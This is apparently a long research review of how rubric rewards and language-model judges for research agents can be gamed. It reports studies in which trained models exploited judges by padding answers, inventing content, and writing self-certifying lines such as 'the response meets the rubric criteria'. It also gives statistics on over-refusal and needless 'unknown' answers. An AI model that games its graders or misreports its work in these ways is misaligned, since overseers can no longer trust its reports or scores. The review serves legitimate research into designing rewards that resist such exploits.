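All of these rates depend on how a language model reads the certificates. To measure how much, the developers changed only the verifier and kept the same rubrics that Opus 5 had written for the hard tasks, the same attacks by GPT-5.5 and the same judge's scores. Of the 45 rubrics, 15 (33.3%) counted as exploited with Claude Opus 5 as verifier, 30 (66.7%) with Gemini-3.8-flash, and 34 (75.6%) with GPT-5.6-sol.

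All three verifiers agreed on the 15 answers that Opus flagged. At least one of the other two rejected 21 more. Some of the reasons they gave concern honesty as a whole, while others concern a single missing requirement or a figure credited to the wrong source. Opus may be too lenient, or the other two may treat small omissions as dishonesty.

GPT-5.6-sol, the strictest verifier, also rejected three of the 45 honest answers, each with some justification. One answer, for example, left out the caution about a small study that its own certificate required. The developers' honest answers therefore did not always meet the developers' own standard.

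One of the developers had earlier rated 40 answers without seeing the Opus verifier's verdicts and agreed with it on 38, which suggests its verdicts were sensible on ordinary cases. But nobody has rated the 21 disputed answers by hand, and those are the ones that matter. The published rates are more likely too low than too high, because the main results all come from an Opus verifier, the most lenient of the three in this comparison. The ranking of the rubric writers might also change, because the developers repeated the comparison for only one of them.

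Changing the attacker made much less difference. Against Opus 5's rubrics on the hard tasks, the Opus attacker succeeded 16 times and the GPT-5.5 attacker 15 times, though not always on the same tasks.

### Would an ordinary policy find the same answers?

The attacker was told to maximize its score and ignore honesty, but a policy at the start of training has no such instructions and usually doesn't see the rubric. The developers therefore ran a small experiment without an attacker. For 18 of the hard tasks, a Claude Opus model wrote a rubric, and a Claude Sonnet model wrote five answers in the normal way, without seeing the rubric. The judge then scored all five.

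On 13 of the 18 tasks, at least one of the five answers was honest, and the top-scoring answer was honest in all 13. On the other five tasks, every answer violated the certificate, so no rubric could have selected an honest one. Across all 18 tasks, the highest-scoring answer violated the certificate 27.8% of the time, while an answer picked at random would have done so 44.4% of the time.

Among answers that a model writes on its own, these faulty rubrics favored the honest ones, which is the strongest reason not to use the exploit rates to predict what training would do. Under GRPO, an honest answer would have received the largest advantage on each of the 13 tasks. On the other five, GRPO could only have reinforced one violation over another.

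However, training repeats the selection many times, so the policy may learn to write answers that were absent from its first five attempts. The attacker's results show that high-scoring unsupported answers exist for many rubrics. Testing whether a policy would find them requires training models on rubric scores, which ImpossibleRubrics did not do. Eighteen tasks and one rubric writer are too few to settle the question.

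### "No evidence" and "no effect"

A rubric can also reward an overclaim that sounds modest. The developers had to correct a task about vitamin D because "no effect" was an overclaim too. A rubric writer who wants to stop an agent from inventing a benefit may easily make the mistake of rewarding the claim that there is no benefit, which also needs evidence.

Medical statisticians have complained about this confusion for decades. *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding veins that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested it needed 1,800. The investigators concluded that the treatments worked equally well, but their data were compatible with a difference of up to 20 percentage points in the cure rate. In another example, only five of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after a heart attack had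 found a statistically significant benefit, but all the trials together showed a 22% reduction in deaths. Cochrane's *interpreting statistical significance* likewise calls it wrong to claim "no effect" when the confidence interval includes important benefits or harms.

The ivermectin review contains both situations, along with a question that no trial addressed.

| Question | Evidence in the review | What an honest answer can claim |
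|---|---|---|
| Does ivermectin prevent infection? | No trials | The reviewers found no trial that tested it |
| Does it reduce deaths in hospital? | 3 trials, 230 people; risk ratio 0.60 (0.14 to 2.51) | The effect is unknown and could be a large benefit or a large harm |
| Does it improve quality of life for people with mild illness? | 1,358 people; difference in physical score 0.00 (−0.98 to 0.98) | It makes little or no difference |

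An answer of zero is close to correct for the last question but unsupported for the other two. A rubric that gives points for "0.0%" or "no benefit" regardless of the question would reward it in all three cases. If the rubric instead gives points only for "the evidence is insufficient", it would mark down a correct answer to the last question.

Search agents face the same problem when they find nothing. Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026), in *When Absence Is Evidence*, work out when a failure to find something justifies the answer "no". The evidence has to be complete and cover everything the question covers. Suppose the question is whether any paper at a conference had a certain phrase in its title. If the phrase is missing from the official index of all the papers, the answer is no. The answer is unknown if the phrase is missing only from the top 20 results of a keyword search, or from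 a complete index of just the main track.

Three models were tested on 2,500 pairs of examples. The two examples in each pair had the same question and facts, and differed only in how much the evidence covered. Without special instructions, Qwen3.5-9B wrongly answered "no" on 37% of the examples where the answer was unknown, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 41% and Gemma-4-12B on 76%. The models did worst when they had to infer from the type of source that a list was incomplete. On those examples, no model was right more than 28% of the time under any of the four main prompts. All three models are fairly small, but developers might well use models like these as cheap judges.

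An agent that searches the web nearly always sees only a small part of the results, such as the top 20. It can honestly write that it found no trial in patients over eighty and describe where it looked, but it usually can't claim that no such trial exists. A criterion such as "states that no trial has been done" would therefore train an agent to overclaim, even if whoever wrote it meant to reward an honest null result.

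The fact-checking prompt in *LLMpedia* (2026) has three verdicts, "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient", and a strict rule that a claim is never "refuted" just because the evidence doesn't mention it. Without the rule, a naive judge treats such claims as contradicted by the evidence. Either "refuted" or "insufficient" might justify withholding points from a research agent, but only a refuted claim is known to be false. A rubric that records only "met" or "not met" doesn't capture this difference.

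### What the controls reveal about over-refusal

The easiest way to get a low exploit rate would be to write a rubric that rewards refusal on every question. The 48 answerable tasks test for this. Three Claude models wrote rubrics for them under the same neutral instructions, and the judge scored three prepared answers to each task: a correct one, a confident wrong one and a polished refusal. The correct answer scored highest in all 144 cases.

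So the rubrics were not rewarding refusal across the board, but the test is too easy to distinguish a careful rubric from an overcautious one. The generic rubric that penalizes hedging also passed all 36 cases the developers tried, even though the attacker had exploited that rubric on 64% of the hard tasks.

The prepared refusals are also weaker than what an attacker who could see the rubric might write. The developers did try to build an attacker that would argue that the evidence was insufficient for a question with a clear answer. In 11 of 36 attempts, the model declined and gave the correct answer instead, and none of the other 25 attempts beat the correct answer. That result is reassuring, but a policy trained on a reward that favors "not found" would not decline to make the argument as this model did.

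Min and colleagues found that models pushed toward caution can quickly start to over-refuse. Once they had explained the rules to Qwen3.5-9B, telling it to fall back on "unknown" cut its false "no" answers from 27% to 13% but raised its needless "unknown" answers from 13% to 31%. A reward could plausibly have the same effect, which is why *Abstain-R1* (2026) counts how often its model answers "I don't know" to questions that have an answer.

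Nobody has measured this drawback for the two remedies that lowered the exploit rate. The developers did not run the controls on rubrics written with the added instruction about faithfulness, and they could not run them on rubrics made from certificates because the answerable tasks have no certificates.

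## What the rubrics used to train and test research agents give credit for

ImpossibleRubrics tested rubrics that models had just written for deliberately difficult tasks. The developers of some research agents and benchmarks have published the prompts, reward formulas and sample criteria they actually used. These give most of the credit to content that some source supports. They rarely give explicit credit for reporting a gap, and the clearest deterrent to fabrication is a separate check on citations.

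### How DR Tulu's rubrics change during training

DR Tulu is the best-documented case. Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and trained it to imitate about 16,000 research runs, most of them by GPT-5. They then used GRPO on about 9,000 questions for 4,000 steps, which took 70 days. The rubrics changed during this second stage:

1. Before training, a program searches the web or a database of papers for each question. A language model reads the top ten results and writes a first set of criteria, which stay in use throughout.
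2. At each training step, the policy writes eight reports on the question.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the eight reports, the search results behind them and the current criteria. It compares the reports and writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones describe strengths that the current criteria miss, and negative ones describe faults.
4. GPT-4.1-mini, the judge, scores each report on each criterion.
5. The program deletes any new criterion on which all eight reports scored the same. Of the rest, it keeps the five on which scores varied most.

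(About 4,000 of the questions came from a dataset that already had rubrics, which replaced the first set.)

Writing criteria during training lets developers respond to faults they didn't foresee. In a small experiment, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey article, and some of its outputs contained Python code. New negative criteria penalized the irrelevant code, which then became less common. The same process could penalize invented figures if GPT-4.1 recognizes them, and GPT-4.1 has the search results to check them against.

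Deleting a criterion on which all the reports score the same does no harm at that step, because GRPO learns only from differences within the group, but it could do harm later. Suppose GPT-4.1 writes a criterion against figures without a source, and all eight reports contain such figures. They all lose the same points, so the program deletes the criterion. If the policy later writes one honest report and seven with invented figures, the honest one gets no credit for avoiding them until GPT-4.1 writes the criterion again.

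### What DR Tulu's reward says about gaps and inventions

The two prompts for writing rubrics, as printed in the paper, don't mention missing evidence, uncertainty or invented content. Some of the rubrics may still cover these, because GPT-4.1 could write such criteria without being told to.

The prompt for the first set requires at least five "answer critical" elements, each linked to passages in the search results. An answer would therefore earn points for admitting a gap only if one of those passages mentioned the gap. The prompt for new criteria is a little more favorable to honesty. Under it, negative criteria should target active mistakes rather than missing features, and an invented figure is an active mistake.

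The judge sees the question, the report and one criterion, but no search results, so it can't check whether a figure came from a source. Only the wording of the criterion protects against invention. Shao and colleagues distinguish assertive criteria, which state specific content that the report should contain, from descriptive ones, which only name a topic. They warn that a model can meet a descriptive criterion by hallucinating facts. A language model classified 56% of the first set and 52% of the new ones as assertive, compared with 22% of criteria written without any search. So invented facts could satisfy up to about half of DR Tulu's criteria, although some of those concern only style.

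Three smaller rewards are added to the rubric score. One is for format, with half given for marking off the answer in the required way, 30% for including at least one citation and 20% for making at least one search. Another increases with the number of searches, up to three, regardless of what they find.

The third reward is for citations, and it does penalize unsupported content. A judge compares each claim with the passages cited for it and decides whether they fully support it, partly support it or don't support it. If a claim has no citation, the judge decides whether it needed one. An invented figure scores zero if it has no citation or has one that doesn't support it. "I found no such trial" gets full marks if the judge decides it needs no citation.

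However, the penalty is small because the score is an average over all the claims in the report. This average makes up 60% of the citation reward, and the other 40% depends on whether the citations point to real search results. In a report with 40 claims, one invented figure lowers the citation reward by 0.6/40 = 0.015.

The citation reward was also off for most of the run. Shao and colleagues turned it off at step 650 because it had stopped improving results and was slowing training, then turned it back on at step 3,350 when citation quality dropped. This suggests that the rubric score alone didn't keep claims tied to sources. In a separate comparison, though, overall performance was similar whether or not training included the citation reward.

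Imitating GPT-5 may have been the only part of DR Tulu's training that explicitly taught it to admit gaps. GPT-5's prompt for the runs DR Tulu imitated includes an instruction to say so when evidence is thin or sources disagree. DR Tulu's own prompt has no such instruction. It requires evidence for every non-trivial claim and tells the model to answer only when it has enough information for "a complete response", but it doesn't cover cases where that information doesn't exist.

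Even so, the trained model can report gaps in the evidence. In a published example report on how a variant of the gene CACNA1A causes disease, DR Tulu names the most likely mechanism, but it also writes that the literature it retrieved contains no direct tests of this variant, and it lists experiments that would settle the question. The example shows that training on these rewards doesn't necessarily eliminate this behavior, but the developers chose it, so it isn't evidence of how often the model reports gaps.

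### Training only on questions that have an answer

*DEEPRUBRIC* gathers evidence before writing each research question. A language model takes a topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers and divides it into smaller and smaller sub-questions. It retrieves documents for each sub-question and keeps only those that the documents help answer. From the resulting tree of about 55 sub-questions, the model writes one research question and a rubric averaging seven criteria. GPT-5.1 then checked the question–rubric pairs, revising 91.5% and rejecting 7.9%, which left 9,064.

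About 58% of the criteria are factual, meaning they check whether the report states information that particular documents support. The others concern comparison, synthesis or reasoning. All weights are between 0 and 1, so no criterion subtracts points.

This construction means that "not found" is almost never the right answer to a factual criterion, because the supporting documents exist and, during training, the agent searches the collections the question came from. The main exception would be a document reporting that something is unknown. A criterion about reasoning might also give credit for discussing the limits of the evidence, but the published description doesn't mention any that do.

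An agent can still fail to find a document that exists. If it honestly reports "not found", it earns nothing for that criterion. An invented figure usually earns nothing either, because a well-written factual criterion includes the correct figure. But a lucky guess earns the points, so guessing has a higher expected score than admitting failure, as in an exam without negative marking.

The citation reward is too small to discourage guessing much. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the rubric score makes up 50% of the total reward, format and citations 20% each, and searching 10%. If the citation reward works as it does in DR Tulu, one unsupported claim among 40 lowers the total reward by 0.2 × 0.015 = 0.003. Meeting one of seven equally weighted criteria raises it by 0.5/7, or about 0.07. A guess therefore raises the expected reward if it has more than about a 4% chance of meeting a criterion.

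DR Tulu's training is less restrictive in this respect. Many of its questions came from real users, and some may have no answer. But Shao and colleagues had a language model select the questions, based partly on whether responses could be graded against a single answer or a clear rubric. A question whose best answer is "nobody has measured this" might well fail that test.

### Criteria written by experts

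People can write criteria without starting from search results. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, published 101 research questions with 2,593 criteria, all written and reviewed by people. The criteria have weights from −5 to +5, and the scoring formula is the same as DR Tulu's. They used the rubrics to test three commercial agents, and the best, Gemini Deep Research, scored 67.7%.

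The criteria fall into six categories:

- points the user explicitly asked for
- points a well-informed reader would expect
- synthesis of information
- use of references
- quality of communication
- following instructions

None of the categories is about uncertainty or missing evidence, although individual criteria in any of them could be. The negative criteria penalize problems such as factual errors, irrelevance and excessive length. Sharma and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,593 criteria are negative or how many concern uncertainty, so it's unclear from their paper how much credit an agent would get for admitting a gap.

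The criteria on references come closest to penalizing fabrication, since they cover whether the references support the claims. But the judge is instructed to use only what is in the report, so it cannot check a claim against its source. Judges also disagreed with human graders slightly more often about references than about most other categories.

Longer reports tended to score higher, with a correlation between length and score of about 0.24 to 0.28 for the Gemini and OpenAI agents. Sharma and colleagues attribute this partly to longer reports containing more of the required information. That is reasonable, but a report that fills its gaps with invented content would also appear to contain more.

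### An agent that asks instead of answering

In *LIFESEARCH*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on the LifeSearch benchmark, which has 203 practical research tasks, such as comparing universities or summarizing population data, and 4,014 grading criteria. Two of the agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, sometimes asked the user a follow-up question instead of doing the research. Nobody was there to reply, so the run could end without a report for the judge to grade.

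A missing report meets no criteria, so it would score zero under the formula. If a developer trained an agent on this score, any report that met a single criterion would score higher than a question, however useful the question. The low score was fair in these tests because the instructions said not to ask for help. GPT-5.6 Sol can't have asked a question instead of submitting a report too often, since it had the highest score of all the agents, at 63.4%. Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

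An agent can say in a finished report that evidence is missing, which is different from asking a question. LifeSearch leaves some room to reward this. The task writers built each task around skills such as planning a search, resolving conflicts between sources, or "uncertainty handling", which includes acknowledging missing evidence and stating limitations. In one task, the user wants five years of population figures for the Chinese city of Kunshan and asks the agent to mark any missing years and explain what it couldn't obtain. The agent would earn points for admitting a gap if a criterion rewarded it. The criteria have only positive weights, however, so an agent that invents a figure can fail to earn points but can't lose any.

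One published result shows a disadvantage of disclosing a fault. The task was to describe a software repository as it stood on July 20, 2026. DeepSeek-V4 Pro began its report by warning that some figures dated from August 21. The judge failed the report on the criterion that all information should be from July 20 or earlier, citing the August dates. The verdict was correct, but the judge is given only the question, the report and the criterion, so it would have had more trouble failing a report that gave the same figures without their dates.

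### How often judges notice planted faults

A rubric with good penalties still depends on a judge that detects faults. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so in *Time to REFLECT*. They took research agents' reports and records of their reasoning and searches, some of them from DR Tulu, and had a language model insert one fault into a copy of each. Two people checked every pair of original and altered copy. The set contains 140 faults in reasoning, 132 in the use of tools and 200 in final reports.

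The judge scored the original and the faulty copy separately, and was correct only if it gave the original a higher score. Ties counted as failures, so a judge that gave every report the same score would get 0%, and chance performance is not 50%. The table shows the percentage correct for some of the 14 judges. Its last column covers only report faults that concern faithfulness, the category closest to fabrication.

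| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports | Reports, faithfulness only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 9.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 | 30.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 | 33.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 | 51.8 |

No judge exceeded 55% overall on any of the three kinds of work. Newer judges may do better, and many of the failures may have been ties in which the judge missed the fault. In training, though, a tie gives the faulty report the same reward as the original.

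With a rubric, judging reports piece by piece raised GPT-5.4's result from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. Picking the original from a group with four to seven faulty versions was harder than scoring a single pair, especially for records of the agents' reasoning and searches. GRPO also compares several outputs, so the results for single pairs may overstate how well the judges would work in training.

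A judge can miss most of these faults and still produce a reward that raises an agent's benchmark scores. Shao and colleagues trained one version of DR Tulu with Qwen3-8B as both the judge and the rubric writer. After 1,000 steps, its average benchmark score had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 for the version that used GPT models in those roles. Yet Qwen3-8B has the worst result on reports in the table, so a rising benchmark score is weak evidence that the judge is catching invented content.

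A judge did much better in a similar test in *DEEPRUBRIC*, which replaced three to five facts, such as names and dates, with plausible errors in each of 750 reports. With rubrics built from the evidence, the judge scored the original above the altered version in 93.9% of pairs. With rubrics written from the question and a search, it did so in 86.8%. Each altered report contained more errors than those in *Time to REFLECT*, and the criteria often stated the correct facts.

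That second advantage disappears when an agent invents a finding to fill a real gap in the evidence. If no trial has measured the drug's effect in patients over eighty, the rubric can't contain a correct figure for the judge to compare with the invented one. The 93.9% shows that specific criteria help a judge notice when known facts are wrong, but it doesn't measure how often a judge would catch invented answers to questions that have no known answer.

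### What weak detection does to a penalty

If a judge catches half of all fabrications, the average penalty per fabrication is half the nominal penalty. A developer could double the penalty to compensate, but only if the judge seldom flags honest content.

In the earlier calculation for one criterion, the judge never penalized an honest "not found". Suppose that it does so with probability f. As before, the criterion is worth w points, the penalty is v, the judge credits an invention with probability q and penalizes it with probability d, and "not found" earns a share h of the points. Invention now pays when

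(q − h)w > (d − f)v

The penalty only works through d − f, the difference between how often the judge flags inventions and how often it flags honest content.

In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) measured this kind of difference for a judge with 14 billion parameters in a simulated customer support desk. The judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply. Certain faults left the reply unchanged, so the judge saw the same text as in runs without faults. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the runs without faults just as often, so the difference was zero. A penalty based on those flags would not deter the faults, however large it was.

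Suppose a judge flags 50% of inventions and 30% of honest statements. With w = 10, q = 0.8 and h = 0, the penalty has to exceed 40 points to make invention score worse than honesty, compared with 8 points for a perfect judge. But with a penalty of 40, reporting a genuine figure earns 10 points and loses an average of 12, so the agent would score best by leaving the subject out of its report.

An average detection rate can also hide large differences between kinds of invented claims. Mohammadi inserted four invented promises into the support desk's replies. The judge flagged one every time, but flagged the other three only once in 42 attempts. A policy trained with this judge could learn to stop making the first promise and still be rewarded for making the other three.

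## What happens when a model is trained on rubric scores

A flaw in a judge or rubric changes a model's behavior only if the model learns to exploit it during training. Several groups have trained models on rubric scores and then checked the answers using measures that were not part of the reward. Most of these models answered medical or science questions from memory in a single reply. The experiments therefore show how rubric rewards change written answers in general, but none counted how often models invented findings when the evidence was missing.

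### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran the most detailed of these experiments. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open chat model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. For each subject, they did two runs that differed only in the judge, which was GPT-4o-mini in one and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in the other.

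Every 25 training steps, the policy answered 300 test questions. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the answers using the same criteria as the training judge. The panel's grades never affected the reward.

A rising score from the training judge can mean better answers or more judging errors. To separate the two, Mahmoud and colleagues looked only at newly credited criteria, which the training judge marks as met now but marked as not met 25 steps earlier. They define

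exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

If the judge newly credits criteria worth 100 points and every panel member rejects the credit for 40 of those points, the rate is 40%. A credit counts as an error only if the whole panel rejects it, so the true error rate is probably higher.

| Training judge | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
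|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, the weak judge was giving about two thirds of its new credit for things no panel member could find in the answers. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, also started near 39% in medicine and rose about 25 points.

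The answers improved for a while. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and then slipped to 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450. At step 450, the policy trained with the strong judge scored 0.316.

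Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel. They had the policy write answers while it could see the rubric, then measured how probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. When the weak judge provided the reward, this probability stopped rising partway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same split with a newer policy, Qwen3-8B, and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On a hard subset of HealthBench, the training judge's score rose to 72%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's score for the same answers peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. The paper's remedy is to leave a random part of each rubric out of the reward at each step, so that no single shortcut earns points every time. Leaving out about half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score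 late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Even then, GPT-4o-mini gave credit that Sonnet rejected on 37% of the medical criteria, compared with 40% without the remedy.

### What the judge credits by mistake

Across their four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 undue credits. GPT-5.4 described how the judge had gone wrong in each case, and the descriptions fell into three groups of similar size:

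- **Part taken for the whole (36.0%).** The criterion requires several things, and the answer contains only some of them.
- **Unstated content taken as stated (34.6%).** In about half of these cases, the judge inferred the required claim from context although the answer never made it. In most of the others, the claim was there but the required reason or qualification was missing.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer covers the right topic or a related idea, but doesn't make the specific claim that the criterion demands.

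As a judge, GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. A stronger judge evidently makes each kind of error less often but still makes all of them.

Crediting unstated content can put an honest null result at a disadvantage even if nobody invents anything. Suppose a criterion asks for the size of the blood-pressure effect in patients over eighty. One report gives the figure for younger adults and adds that the benefit extends to older patients. A judge that infers unstated content may give this report credit. Another report states that no trial has measured the effect in this group, which leaves the judge nothing to infer. The policy would then learn to be vague. Loose matching is more likely than this kind of inference to reward an invented figure, because the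 judge accepts a number on the right topic without checking further. Both examples are extrapolations, since Mahmoud and colleagues didn't record whether the credited answers contained invented content.

### Higher rubric scores and worse answers

A policy can also exploit a rubric that the judge applies correctly. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel members compare answers to 500 medical questions from the original model and the model trained with the strong judge. They judged each pair with the rubric and again without it. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

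In the comparison without a rubric, the panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

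The drop in factual correctness comes closer than any other result in the study to showing that rubric rewards teach fabrication. On the panel's scale, a 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a 3 means three or four, so the drop means about one more incorrect claim per answer.

But the answers had also nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters, and a longer answer has more room for mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues tracked the same questions through training and found that answers that better met the criteria asking for content made more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20). The share of claims that were incorrect was unrelated to how well an answer met these criteria (−0.01). The policy seems to have made more claims of about the same accuracy, rather than learned to invent something when the facts are missing, though readers still get more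 false statements.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics caused the decline by rewarding inclusion far more than accuracy. By weight, 90.2% of the criteria require something to be present, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing. Only 8.6% require the judge to verify that something is correct or absent. After training, the model met 42.5% of the presence criteria, up from 27.6%, but the share of correctness and absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Within that second group, the share of prohibitions it met, such as the one against fabricating eligibility criteria, fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

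The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%, so the policy learned to add cautious language where the rubric rewarded it. But advice to consult a doctor is easy to add to any medical answer and doesn't identify the missing evidence.

Mahmoud and colleagues point out that all the evidence linking completeness to the decline is correlational. Completeness, length and errors rose together in the same training runs, and the study didn't vary one while holding the others fixed.

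The verdict without a rubric also depends on the panel's instructions. The judges were told to rate conciseness, among other qualities, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. With other instructions, they might have rated the trained model higher. Their preference for the original model was also weaker on HealthBench questions, where it won 407 of 718 decided comparisons.

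### Changing the reward to find the cause

Later experiments give better evidence about causes because they changed the reward. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used the same original model and medical rubrics but a different training judge. GPT-5.4 then compared the trained and original models without a rubric, following the same instructions as Mahmoud's panel.

| Training reward | Criteria met | Sentences both correct and needed | Wins against the original | Length in characters |
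|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Rubric score | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Rubric score with two general criteria added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Rubric score with heavier weights on prohibitions | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Rubric score combined with precision | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

One of the two general criteria required every claim to be correct and supported, "with nothing fabricated, misleading, or overconfident". This criterion made almost no difference, though a developer worried about fabrication might well try it first.

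The likely reason is that a single yes-or-no criterion does little to deter false claims in a long answer. RubricHub's medical rubrics average about 26 criteria, so each one has little effect on the score. An answer with one false claim has already failed the new criterion, so further false claims add no penalty. If every answer in a group fails the criterion, it also gives GRPO no training signal.

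The reward that worked, called FORK, scores an answer sentence by sentence. A judge decides whether each sentence is factually correct and whether it is needed. Precision, P, is the share of sentences that pass both tests. With R as the ordinary rubric score, the reward is

2PR / (P + R)

which is low whenever either P or R is low. The policy can no longer make up for false or useless sentences by covering more criteria.

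Only the reward differed between these runs, so the missing penalty for bad content must have caused much of the decline. It is less clear how much of the recovery came from removing false claims and how much from removing padding. Compared with ordinary rubric rewards, FORK raised the conciseness rating by 2.64 points and the factual correctness rating by 0.76.

FORK might also discourage a model from admitting a gap in the evidence. It counts a sentence as needed only if it contributes enough to the rubric's criteria. If no criterion covers missing evidence, a sentence such as "I found no trial in patients over eighty" could count as padding and lower the reward. Ryu and colleagues didn't test such a case.

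Training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics raised its HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physicians' criteria, which assess whether the answer handles the main decision properly. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of this decline to adding up the rubric criteria, because a model can make up for missing the most important one by meeting several easy ones.

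The score rose from 26.0 to 34.9 when the wording of every criterion stayed the same but credit was given only for meeting a whole group of them. It rose to 36.7 when the judge gave one overall score for the full list. A tighter length limit made answers 42% shorter but raised the score only to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. None of these changes returned the score to its starting level.

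Before any training, the same study tested the rubric reward by editing the original model's answers. Naming one more relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, no more than the change from rewording an answer.

The preference for the original model doesn't extend to every kind of task. After training on rubrics for writing and for dialogue, two judges working without a rubric both preferred the trained model. In science, GPT-5.6-luna preferred the original model in 90.3% of comparisons, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%. Because judges can disagree this much, a win rate from a single judge, like those in the table above, is weaker evidence than it looks.

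### Answers that vouch for themselves

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the clearest example of fabrication. They first trained a small model to imitate answers that a larger model had written while able to see the rubric. They then trained the small model on rubric scores for science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the judge.

One task was to derive a probability distribution in physics. The trained model wrote that its answer presented the derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks even though the required content was missing. A differently trained model did set out equations, and its answer scored 0.648.

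By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the model's answers for language of this kind. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers and was told to give no credit for merely claiming correctness or compliance, the model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so about half of the original score had depended on such claims.

This counts as fabrication, and nobody had planted a bias in the judge. But the tasks had answers, so the model was skipping work it could at least have attempted rather than hiding that the evidence didn't exist.

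The results depended heavily on the starting policy. In a second version, the small model wrote its own answers during the first stage and learned from the larger model's word-by-word predictions on those answers. After this model was trained with the same judge, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score by just 0.005.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, produced similar behavior on purpose. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two judges. One scores the answer against the rubric. The other looks only for a chosen feature, such as a sentence praising the answer. The training reward is

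rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, 0 if not)

Because the environment records the two parts separately, an observer can see when the total keeps rising while the rubric score stalls or falls.

Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training. Training on the rubric score alone raised this to 47.4, while training with the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. One self-praising sentence adds 0.5, which is large given that the paper's analysis counts an answer as successful when its rubric score exceeds 0.5. Training on a reward with a large bias can greatly lower answer quality, but an ordinary judge's biases may well be smaller.

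### Which errors a policy finds first

Wang, Hao and colleagues tested four biases on each of two tasks, medical conversations and following detailed instructions. The policy learned to exploit six of the eight combinations, at very different speeds. To explain the differences, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 training steps, before any exploitation began. This ratio is the odds that a good answer contains the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. A value above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers.

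| Task | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical conversations | Warm closing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical conversations | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Medical conversations | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Following instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Following instructions | Three-part format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Following instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

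Within each task, the policy learned a bias sooner when the feature tended to accompany good answers. It learned the biases in the same order when Wang, Hao and colleagues made the bonus smaller or larger. A plausible explanation is that the reward for good work also reinforces whatever else the answer contains. But each task had only three biases, and they differed in other ways, such as how often the policy produced the features at the start.

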